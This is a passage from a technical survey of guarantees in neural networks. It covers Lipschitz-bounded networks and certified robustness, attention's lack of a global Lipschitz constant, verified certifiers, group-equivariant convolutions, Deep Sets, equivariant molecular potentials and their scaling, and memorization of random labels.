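On CIFAR-10, both networks also trained on generated images. Without them, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised its ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. Extra data help, but with diminishing returns. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 5% each time the training set doubles, according to a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert that Brau and colleagues cite.

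On ImageNet, LipNeXt's large gain is at radius 1. At radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points, which is correct when compared with earlier networks that did not use generated pictures. BRONet with generated pictures is only half a point behind LipNeXt, and it has 86 million weights compared with LipNeXt's 2 billion. LipNeXt used no generated pictures here, so it might improve further with them. Width helped more than depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width brought no gain.

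Lipschitz-bounded networks still have much lower ordinary accuracy than unconstrained ones. LipNeXt reaches 57.0% on ImageNet, compared with 82.0% for the unmodified transformer that Michaeli and Soudry used as a baseline. Certified accuracy at small radii also trades off against certified accuracy at large radii. In the comparison without generated pictures, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 was 49.0%, from an AOL network whose ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each of the two radii.

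### Why attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. A small example shows the reason. Take three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers c, −c and x, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The output at the third position is

y(x) = (c·e^(cx) − c·e^(−cx) + x·e^(x²)) / (e^(cx) + e^(−cx) + e^(x²)).

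At x = 0, the three attention weights are equal and y = 0. The slope there is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. No single number L bounds this slope for every c, even though the layer's parameters stay the same.

Changing x changes the scores cx and −cx at a rate proportional to c, which shifts attention from one of the first two tokens to the other. The values of these tokens are 2c apart, so the effect of this shift is also proportional to c, and the slope therefore grows with c². Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because the scores are products of inputs, and the inputs can be arbitrarily large. The softmax itself has a constant of 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) and Luo and colleagues both found this value, while some earlier work had given it as 1. If all tokens stay within a bounded region, attention has a finite constant, but it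 may be very large.

Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar problem. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This turns (1.01, 0.99) into (1, −1) and (0.99, 1.01) into (−1, 1), which amplifies the difference between the two vectors by a factor of 100. The factor is larger when the entries are closer together.

Computing attention scores from the distances between queries and keys, instead of their dot products, gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every transformer component that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

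### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much performance a language model loses when its Lipschitz constant is bounded. They modified attention and the residual connections so that both had finite Lipschitz constants, removed layer normalization, and limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices throughout training. They trained with Muon, an algorithm whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. After each update, one of their methods reduces the weight matrices' singular values just enough to guarantee that none exceeds a chosen limit.

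Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10. It predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. They matched the baseline only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. At that bound, the certified radius for a margin of ordinary size is roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small to be useful.

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ assumes the worst case in every layer at once, and the network seems to operate far below it. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in this network and 148,480 in the unconstrained one. The constraints therefore had an effect, but a measurement on one batch does not guarantee that values stay this small on other inputs. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that such small values could make it easier to compute with fewer digits.

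Bounding the network reduced accuracy less on easier tasks. A transformer with 2 million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. On CIFAR-10, a simple network with a bound of 15.2 matched the accuracy of an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8, about 45%, and was more accurate on adversarial examples.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, redesigned attention to obtain a constant of 1 in one respect. They treat the vector x at the current position (the query) separately from the context, the collection of tokens y₁, …, yₙ that it attends to. Their attention layer computes

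x − η Σₛ aₛ Ayₛ,

where A is a weight matrix, η is a step size, and the attention weights aₛ are the softmax of the scores x·Ayₛ. Standard attention has separate matrices for scores and values, but here A serves both purposes. This makes the layer a step of gradient descent on a convex function of x.

If all the vectors are single numbers, the slope in x is 1 − ηV, where V is the attention-weighted variance of the numbers Ayₛ. V lies between 0 and the largest (Ayₛ)². If η is at most 2 divided by this maximum, the slope lies between −1 and 1, as in the residual ReLU layer. For example, with tokens of 10 and −10 and A = 1, η can be at most 0.02.

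The permitted step size therefore depends on how large the tokens can be. Furuya and colleagues assume that all inputs come from a bounded region and calculate a separate region and limit on η for each layer. With these limits, the whole transformer is 1-Lipschitz in the query for any fixed context, regardless of the number of tokens. It also has a finite Lipschitz constant in the context for any fixed query, but this constant can exceed 1 and depends on the region and the number of layers. In a chatbot, changing a word of the prompt changes the context of every later position, so the bound of 1 does not cover such a change.

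They also prove that, on a bounded region, these transformers can approximate arbitrarily well any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a given Lipschitz constant in the context.

For text, Euclidean distance may not be the most useful measure, because words do not change by small amounts. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer with respect to edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another), so the certified radius is a number of edits.

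### From the theorem to the program

A certificate is only as reliable as the value of L used to compute it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the published GloRo program certify predictions that were not robust.

One was a bug that appeared when weights were small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for recognizing handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This leaves the product of the two layers' constants essentially unchanged, but after enough repetitions the program computed constants that were far too small. It then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images that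 the program had declared robust.

Another bug made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the margin is then zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output. The third problem was that rounding made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 when weights were extremely small, which would make the certified radius infinite.

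Even correct code would not have guaranteed valid certificates, because power iteration can underestimate spectral norms. The method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and measures how much W stretches the result. The spectral norm is the most that W can stretch any vector, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. An estimate of L that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

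Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, which is never less than the spectral norm. It then replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value and so makes the largest one dominate, and takes an additional square root at the end for each replacement. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true spectral norm is 2:

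| Number of iterations | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Power iteration from (0, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 1 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 1 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 1 | 2.001 |

Dividing by 1.581 instead of 2 would make the radius 26% too large. In the worst case, such as the start (0, 1), the estimate never improves. A random start almost never lies exactly in such a direction, but a proof has to exclude that possibility.

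Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The certifier computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and rounds in the safe direction when it has to approximate. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of the test predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Another 1.72% of the images were not certified but withstood attacks, so they may or may not be robust.

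The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. On CIFAR-10, its network had an ordinary accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141 (36/255). Computing the bounds took hours. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

Rounding can affect the network as well as the certifier. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. For example, bfloat16 stores 0.6 as 0.6015625 and 0.8 as 0.80078125, so the rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) becomes a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.0016. Over 32 such layers the factor grows to 1.05, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 would overstate the radius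 by 5%.

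## Equivariance to general symmetry groups, from 2016

Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees changes nearly every pixel, so a Lipschitz bound gives no useful guarantee about the network's output. Ordinary convolution gives none either, because its filters shift across the image without rotating. Such a guarantee would be useful for microscope slides and molecules, which have no natural orientation. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) used group theory to extend convolution from shifts to rotations and reflections.

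### Groups, actions and orbits

Four rotations map a square grid of pixels onto itself, those by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counterclockwise. They are written e, r, r² and r³. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the four. For example, r² followed by r³ is a rotation of 450 degrees, which is equivalent to r. Each rotation also has an inverse that undoes it, as r³ undoes r. A group is a set of transformations that contains the one that changes nothing, the inverse of every member, and the result of doing any two members in a row.

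Whole-pixel shifts also form a group. Combining them with the quarter-turns gives a larger group called p4, in which order matters. Shifting the point (1, 0) one step right and then turning it about the origin moves it to (2, 0), then to (0, 2). Turning it first and then shifting it moves it to (0, 1), then to (1, 1).

An action of a group is a rule for how its members transform some kind of object. For an image f, the rule is

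(gf)(x) = f(g⁻¹x),

so the transformed image has at position x whatever the original had at the place that g carries to x. The same group can act on other objects in other ways. Quarter-turns can act on a list of four numbers, for instance, with r moving every number one place along and the last one to the front. Equivariance still means f(gx) = g f(x), but the action on the output may differ from the action on the input.

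The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from it. Under the quarter-turns, most images have an orbit of four images, but a centered plus sign has an orbit of one because every quarter-turn leaves it unchanged.

### Building the group convolution

A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbor on the right is not equivariant to rotation. Suppose a pixel has the value 1, with neighbors 5 on the right and 1 below. The filter outputs 5 − 1 = 4 at that pixel. Rotating the image a quarter-turn counterclockwise about the pixel moves the lower neighbor to the right, and the output there becomes 1 − 1 = 0. If the filter were equivariant, the output would still be 4, because rotating the original output about this pixel doesn't change the value at the pixel itself.

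Cohen and Welling apply the same filter in all four orientations. At this pixel the layer then has four outputs:

| | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After a quarter-turn | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The values are the same, but each has moved to the next orientation. At other pixels, the values also move to a new position. The layer therefore produces four planes from one image, one for each orientation, and rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates every plane by 90 degrees and moves it into the next plane's place.

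In symbols, the layer computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where ψ is the filter, y runs over the pixels, and g runs over p4, so that each g specifies a position and an orientation. Suppose now that u is any member of the group and we transform the image by it. The output at g becomes Σ_y f(u⁻¹y) ψ(g⁻¹y). Writing y = uz, which only changes the order of the sum, turns this into

Σ_z f(z) ψ(g⁻¹uz) = Σ_z f(z) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹z) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g),

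which is the old output, transformed by u. The proof makes no use of the values in ψ, so the property holds for all weights.

The next layer reads four planes, so each of its filters has four sheets of weights. For each new orientation, the layer turns every sheet and moves it to the next plane. One possible filter adds the "right" and "up" values at the same position, which gives 4 + 2 = 6 in the example. In the other orientations it adds "up" and "left", then "left" and "down", then "down" and "right", which gives 3, 1 and 4. After the input is turned, the four results are 4, 6, 3 and 1, which is the original list moved along by one place, as equivariance requires. Such a filter detects a combination of features with a certain angle between them, whichever way the combination points.

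All four planes of a feature must share one bias, because a bias on the "right" plane alone would stay there when a turn of the input moves that plane's values to another plane. Activation functions preserve equivariance because they act on each number separately. To make the final answer invariant, the network can take the largest of the four values (4 both before and after the turn) and then pool over all positions. The earlier warnings about borders and downsampling still apply.

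A 3 × 3 filter now has 36 weights for each input feature, compared with nine in an ordinary network. Halving the number of features restores the original number of weights, but the layer uses each weight in four orientations, so it does roughly four times as much arithmetic as an ordinary layer with the same number of weights.

On a dataset of randomly rotated handwritten digits, replacing ordinary convolutions in this way reduced the error rate from 5.03% to 2.28%. The best earlier result was 3.98%. When Cohen and Welling took the largest of the four values after every layer, instead of only at the end, the error rate was 3.21%. This version is just as invariant, but its later layers can't detect how two edges are oriented relative to each other.

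Equivariance to quarter-turns and reflections also helped classify the photographs in CIFAR-10, although the objects in them are usually upright. It lowered the error rate of a 44-layer ResNet from 9.45% to 6.46%, but the gain shrank to 0.67 percentage points when training included flipped and shifted copies of the images. The network may benefit because edges and textures occur in all orientations, even if whole animals and trucks do not.

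The guarantee covers only the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. A rotation by 30 degrees does not map the pixel grid onto itself, so it requires interpolation, which brings back aliasing.

### Linear equivariant layers are convolutions

Is there some other way to build such a layer? For layers of the usual kind there is not, as the case of circular shifts shows. Let L be any linear map that commutes with the shift S, and let w be its output for a spike δ, a row of numbers with a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere. Any row x is a sum of shifted spikes, Σₛ x[s] Sˢδ. Since L is linear and commutes with S, its output is Σₛ x[s] Sˢw, or

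y[t] = Σₛ x[s] w[t − s].

This is the convolution of x with the filter w. Equivariance forces the layer to have this form and leaves w entirely free.

Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved the general result. A network is equivariant to a group if and only if every layer is a convolution over that group, in a suitably generalized sense. The theorem has several conditions:

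- The group is compact. All finite groups are, and so are the rotations in three dimensions. Shifts on an infinite plane are not, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis extends to them with small modifications.
- The group can carry any position in a layer to any other position in that layer.
- Each layer is a linear map followed by an activation function that acts on every position separately.
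- "Equivariant" means that the values in every layer transform correspondingly, and not only the final output.

The last condition is needed because a network whose final-layer weights are all zero computes a constant, which is invariant to every transformation of the input, even if the earlier layers are not convolutions. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this problem by stating the theorem for a single linear map, with a different proof. The theorem also does not cover attention, because attention coefficients depend on the input, which makes the layer nonlinear.

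The generalized sense of "convolution" matters when a layer has fewer positions than the group has members. For example, a layer that must be equivariant to quarter-turns might have only one output plane instead of four. Quarter-turns about the origin leave a spike at the origin unchanged, so they must also leave the layer's response to it unchanged. A 3 × 3 filter then has only three free weights, one for the center, one shared by the four edges and one shared by the four corners. Such a filter cannot distinguish a vertical line from a horizontal one, which is why Cohen and Welling use four planes.

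### Sets and permutations

A set has no order, but a computer has to store its members in one. A network that takes a set as input should therefore be invariant to permutations, the possible orderings of its members. Ten items have 3,628,800 permutations, far too many to give each its own plane.

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, showed that this isn't necessary. Consider a layer that turns M numbers into M numbers with a matrix of weights. Some permutation carries any position to any other, so all the entries on the diagonal must be equal. Some permutation also carries any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the remaining entries must be equal as well. Only two free weights are left, however large M is, and the layer computes

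yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + … + x_M).

With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the input (1, 2, 3) gives (8, 10, 12), and (2, 1, 3) gives (10, 8, 12).

For an invariant output, Zaheer and colleagues use the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the members of the set and φ and ρ are ordinary networks. Addition does not depend on order, so f is invariant for all weights. The form may look too simple for a function like the maximum, but it isn't. Let φ(x) = (x, x²). For the set {3, 5} the sums are 8 and 34. The gap between two numbers is the square root of twice the second sum minus the square of the first, here √(68 − 64) = 2, and the larger number is (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

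Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function has this form if the set's members come from a countable collection, such as the whole numbers. For real numbers, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) quotes a later refinement showing that any continuous invariant function on sets of at most p members has this form with a φ that returns p numbers.

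In one experiment, the network learned to add up the digits in a set of handwritten images. It trained on sets of up to ten images and handled larger sets much better than recurrent networks did. Its answer never depended on the order of the images, but with 50 images it got about 40% of the sums wrong. A network that misreads one digit in a hundred would misread at least one of 50 about that often (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4).

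### Molecules in three dimensions

A neural interatomic potential predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, as a fast substitute for quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it, so the predicted energy should be invariant to rotations and the predicted forces equivariant. Moving the molecule without rotating it should change neither, and swapping two atoms of the same element should only swap their forces.

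Since there are infinitely many rotations, a layer cannot have a plane for each. One solution is to give the network only quantities that rotations do not change. In *Fast, Expressive SE(n) Equivariant Networks through Weight-Sharing in Position-Orientation Space*, Bekkers, Vadgama and colleagues (2023) look for such quantities that preserve all other information. For a pair of points, the distance is enough, because two pairs belong to the same orbit exactly when their distances are equal. Replacing every pair with the number 0 would also be invariant, but it would not distinguish any pair from another.

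For the forces, a network can combine directions with coefficients that it computes from distances. The force on atom i is then

Fᵢ = Σⱼ c(dᵢⱼ) (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance to atom j and c is an ordinary network. Suppose atom i is at the origin, its neighbors are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the coefficients come out as 3 and 0.5. The force is 3 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 2) = (3, 1). After a quarter-turn the neighbors are at (0, 1) and (−2, 0). The distances and coefficients have not changed, so the force is (−1, 3), which is (3, 1) after a quarter-turn. The same reasoning works for any rotation and any network c.

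More elaborate designs also compute with other quantities, whose components mix in known ways under rotation. A quantity's order indicates how much angular detail it can describe. A plain number has order 0, and a vector has order 1. Higher orders make a network more expressive but slower.

The designer also has to choose the right symmetry group. A molecule and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms, so a network that uses only distances gives both the same output. This is correct for predicting energy but not smell, since one form of carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway.

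### What the symmetry fixes and what stays free

Every input belongs to exactly one orbit. If two orbits shared an input, transformations in the group could map any member of one orbit to that input, and from there to any member of the other, so the two orbits would be the same.

An invariant function has f(gx) = f(x) for every g, so it takes the same value throughout an orbit. Conversely, suppose we assign a value to each orbit in any way we like. Since gx and x are always in the same orbit, the resulting function is invariant. The invariant functions are therefore exactly those of the form

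f(x) = h(orbit of x),

with h arbitrary. In *Deep Sets*, the sum identifies the orbit, and ρ plays the part of h.

There are 16 possible 2 × 2 images with black or white pixels, and quarter-turns sort them into six orbits: all white, one black pixel, two side by side, two on a diagonal, three, and all black. A function that answers yes or no for every image is invariant if it gives the same answer throughout each orbit, so 2⁶ = 64 of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions are invariant. The constraint removes more than 99.9% of the functions, but the remaining 64 include every possible combination of answers for the six orbits, so the exact opposite of any invariant function is also invariant.

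Invariance therefore determines which inputs share an answer, but not what that answer is. This reduces the data needed, because one labeled image determines the answer for its whole orbit, so six examples can replace 16. A particular architecture may exclude other functions, for instance if it has too few neurons, but that restriction doesn't come from invariance.

Equivariant functions are almost as free. A designer could pick one input from each orbit and choose its output, which would determine the outputs for the rest of the orbit. The choice is restricted only when the input is itself symmetric. If gx = x, then f(x) = g f(x), so the output must have the same symmetry. For example, suppose an atom lies exactly halfway between two identical ones. A half-turn about any line through the middle atom, perpendicular to the row, only swaps the outer two. The predicted force on the middle atom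 must therefore be unchanged by all these half-turns, so it must be zero, which is physically correct.

### The case for learning symmetry from data

The alternative to building in a symmetry is data augmentation, or training an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies of the examples. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is usually cited for a general argument in favor of this approach. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) summarizes Sutton's argument that attempts to build in structure often lose in the long run, because large enough models can learn the structure themselves.

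The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind to. It dropped the equivariant components of its predecessor. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, write that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in equivariance, while Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2026), in *How simple can you go?*, report that the stated reason was engineering complexity. If the reason was engineering complexity, AlphaFold 3 would be evidence that equivariance is inconvenient, but not that it is unhelpful.

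Earlier work had found that EquiformerV2, an equivariant network for interatomic potentials, improved when it used higher-order quantities, but the higher-order versions also had more weights. In *The Importance of Being Scalable*, Qu and Krishnapriyan (2024) gave the lower-order versions a similar number of weights. Many of these then had errors comparable to those of the order-6 version, and adding weights to the attention mechanism helped most.

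They then designed EScAIP, a network built around fast attention. It ran at least ten times as fast as existing models, used a fifth of the memory, and had the best results on several standard data sets. To test whether it had learned that forces rotate with the system, they compared the forces it predicted for a rotated system with the rotated predictions for the original. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was at least 0.99. For a single force, 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees.

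EScAIP only partly tests whether a network can learn symmetry, however. Its inputs are distances and other quantities that do not change under rotation, and it computes the energy from these alone, so the energy is invariant by construction. The network has to learn equivariance only for the directions of the forces.

Eissler and colleagues trained a transformer with few changes on about 30 million molecular structures, giving it directions as well as distances and two randomly rotated and mirrored copies of each structure. Its average force error on new structures was 29.9 units, compared with 42.5 for PaiNN, an equivariant network. On a benchmark of four small molecules, its average error was 2.6, compared with 1.6 for NequIP, an older equivariant network. But it ran nearly 18 times as fast as NequIP, and its simulations were equally stable over the length of the test. Without pretraining,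 its error was 3.5 and some simulations broke down early.

### Tests at larger scale

The networks in such comparisons differ in many ways besides symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of symmetry by comparing an ordinary transformer with a similar one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in three dimensions. Both networks were equivariant to permutations, and both had to predict how three to ten colliding solid objects would move next. Gravity gives such a scene a preferred direction, so the symmetry holds only if the network receives the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

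With a fixed amount of computation and few examples, the equivariant transformer performed much better than the ordinary one. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer could train on the examples thousands of times.

The result for computation was different. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The loss of both transformers fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. The exponent γ was 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of error. So equivariance lowered the loss by a roughly constant factor but did not make it fall faster as computation increased.

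With an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the computation to halve its loss. But Brehmer and colleagues caution that they counted theoretical operations, and that two of their models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant transformer's many small operations were especially hard to run efficiently, so most of its advantage could disappear when measured in hours, at least until it has more efficient code.

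If extrapolated, the two fitted curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. The exponents are too uncertain for this estimate to be reliable, and Brehmer and colleagues make no claim beyond the range they tested. They studied only one task and two kinds of network.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a stronger effect for interatomic potentials. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, mostly showing each molecule once, and fitted the same power law:

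| Network | How it represents directions | Exponent γ | Loss left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Plain coordinates | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities | 0.403 | 40% |

With these exponents, the gap between the networks keeps growing as they get larger. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ordering when they measured training time instead of operations, which answers the main objection to the earlier study.

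They also tested a soft penalty by training the unconstrained network to predict the forces for each molecule and five randomly rotated copies. This slightly improved how it scaled with data, but the exponent for computation stayed at about 0.14. Because each example took six times as much computation, the fitted law implies a loss about 29% higher for the same amount of computation. In another test, the networks made 100 passes over 1% of the data. Augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting and restored its old exponent, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

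It is less clear that the guarantee itself causes the benefit. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all equivariant, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, a much wider spread than between EGNN and the unconstrained network. The three differ in how much geometric detail they can represent. Within eSEN, raising the highest order from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. Part of the benefit that the study attributes to symmetry may therefore come from the richer descriptions of geometry that equivariant networks happen to use.

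The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. It passed messages between neighboring atoms and performed worse with more layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried ordinary transformers but found them unstable at larger sizes. They did not use denoising pretraining, in which a network first learns to undo random displacements of the atoms. Orb, one of the most successful unconstrained potentials, relies on it, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say their results are not directly comparable with that line of work. All their models fit on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

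Both studies found that equivariance helped even with plenty of data, so its benefits are probably not limited to cases where data are scarce. Neither study establishes what happens at the largest scales. However, the unconstrained potentials show that a fast network with a great deal of pretraining can be competitive without equivariance.

### Accuracy and exactness

These experiments measure accuracy, and a network can become more accurate without having a guarantee. A cosine similarity of 0.99 on test molecules does not bound the error on an unusual molecule. Azulay and Weiss's image classifiers had a similar problem with shifts.

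Nor does an exact guarantee require special layers. For quarter-turns, one can run any classifier f on all four versions of an image and average the results:

F(x) = (f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)) / 4.

Replacing x with rx only changes the order of the four terms, so F is exactly invariant whatever f is, but computing F takes four runs of f instead of one. With infinitely many rotations, averaging over a random sample gives only approximate invariance. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried this with their unconstrained network. It lowered the loss by a constant factor but did not change the exponent, and adding more rotations soon stopped helping.

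Another method, canonicalization, rotates each molecule into a standard pose, applies an ordinary network, and rotates the predicted forces back. The equivariance is exact for all rotations as long as the rule for choosing the pose has no ties. Adaptive polyphase sampling has the same difficulty with ties when choosing a grid. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left such methods for future work, so their results do not show how unconstrained networks made exactly equivariant in this way would scale.

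Molecular simulations should also conserve energy, which is a separate requirement from equivariance. A program repeatedly computes the forces and moves the atoms a tiny distance. The total energy of an isolated molecule should stay constant throughout, and apart from small numerical errors it does if the forces are the slopes of a single energy function. Many networks, including the one by Eissler and colleagues, lose this guarantee because they predict the forces directly, which is faster. Such forces can be equivariant without conserving energy. In two dimensions, for example, the force (−y, x) at the point (x, y) rotates with the scene, but it always pushes counterclockwise around the origin, so a particle circling in that direction gains energy on every lap.

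Eissler and colleagues found that energy stayed approximately constant for a range of small structures but increased without limit for larger ones. In all their simulations, they also corrected the network's forces so that the forces could not push or spin the molecule as a whole. This correction is a fixed calculation that works for any weights. It made the simulations more stable but increased the time per prediction by 10 to 20%.

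## Networks that keep the guarantee and give the wrong answer

The forces predicted by a neural interatomic potential can rotate exactly with the molecule and still all be wrong. This is possible because a property guaranteed by construction holds for every setting of the weights, including useless ones. The guarantee alone does not show that training ever produces such weights, but experiments, mostly from 2016 to 2022, showed that it does. Their main findings still stand, though later work has changed how researchers explain some of them.

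### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes. (This is a different Zhang from the one who brought back blurring.) A picture of a frog might now count as a truck, so there was nothing to learn that would carry over to other pictures. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels:

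| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training did not take much longer than with the correct labels. On new pictures they did no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Convolutional networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise.

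The small Inception network had the same architecture in both runs, so both trained networks have every property that the architecture guarantees. Both are continuous functions, and their convolutions are equivariant to shifts, apart from the effects of borders and strides. However, one network labels 86% of new photographs correctly and the other only 10%.

Architecture does influence accuracy. With true labels, Inception was 33 points more accurate on new pictures than the fully connected network, although both fitted their training examples perfectly. This advantage depends on the labels being related to the pictures, and it disappears in the last column.

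Zhang and colleagues also prove that memorizing takes surprisingly little. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any outputs whatever to n different inputs of d numbers each. It first combines the d numbers into one, chosen so that all n inputs get different values. It then uses n neurons that become active one after another. Suppose three inputs have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the labels require the outputs 1, 0 and 1. The network

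y = 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 6 ReLU(x − 1.5) + 10 ReLU(x − 2.5)

produces exactly these. Only the first neuron is active at x = 1, so its coefficient determines the first output. The second neuron becomes active between 1 and 2, so its coefficient can correct the second output without disturbing the first, and the third works the same way. Other labels would only change the coefficients.

Stronger guarantees would not exclude many random labelings. An exactly shift-invariant network must give two photographs the same answer only if one is a shifted copy of the other, which is rare in a data set. Monotonicity excludes somewhat more, because if one example exceeds another in every input, a monotone network cannot give it the lower score. But with 20 independent inputs, the chance that one of two random examples exceeds the other in all 20 is 2 · 2⁻²⁰, or about one in 524,000. Inputs in real data usually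 correlate, which can make such pairs more common.

A later paper, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), describes networks trained first on randomly labeled pictures and then on fresh ones. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, so the networks had learned something about the pictures themselves even though the labels were random. In other cases it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

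*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the main result remains a puzzle for learning theory. Classical theory attributed good performance on new data to a simple hypothesis class, but a simple class could not fit random labels. These networks can fit them, so their classes evidently aren't simple, yet the networks still do well on new data when trained on true labels. The explanation must therefore involve more than the hypothesis class, and an architectural guarantee describes only that class.

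### Dividing the scores by L

A Lipschitz bound looks more restrictive, and many researchers believed that it made classifiers less capable. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, answered them with a short argument. Suppose a classifier g has the Lipschitz constant L, and let f = g/L. Then

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / L ≤ ‖x − x′‖,

so f is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change which one is highest, so f and g make the same decision on every input. If L is 100 and g gives the scores 7, 3 and −2, then f gives 0.07, 0.03 and −0.02.

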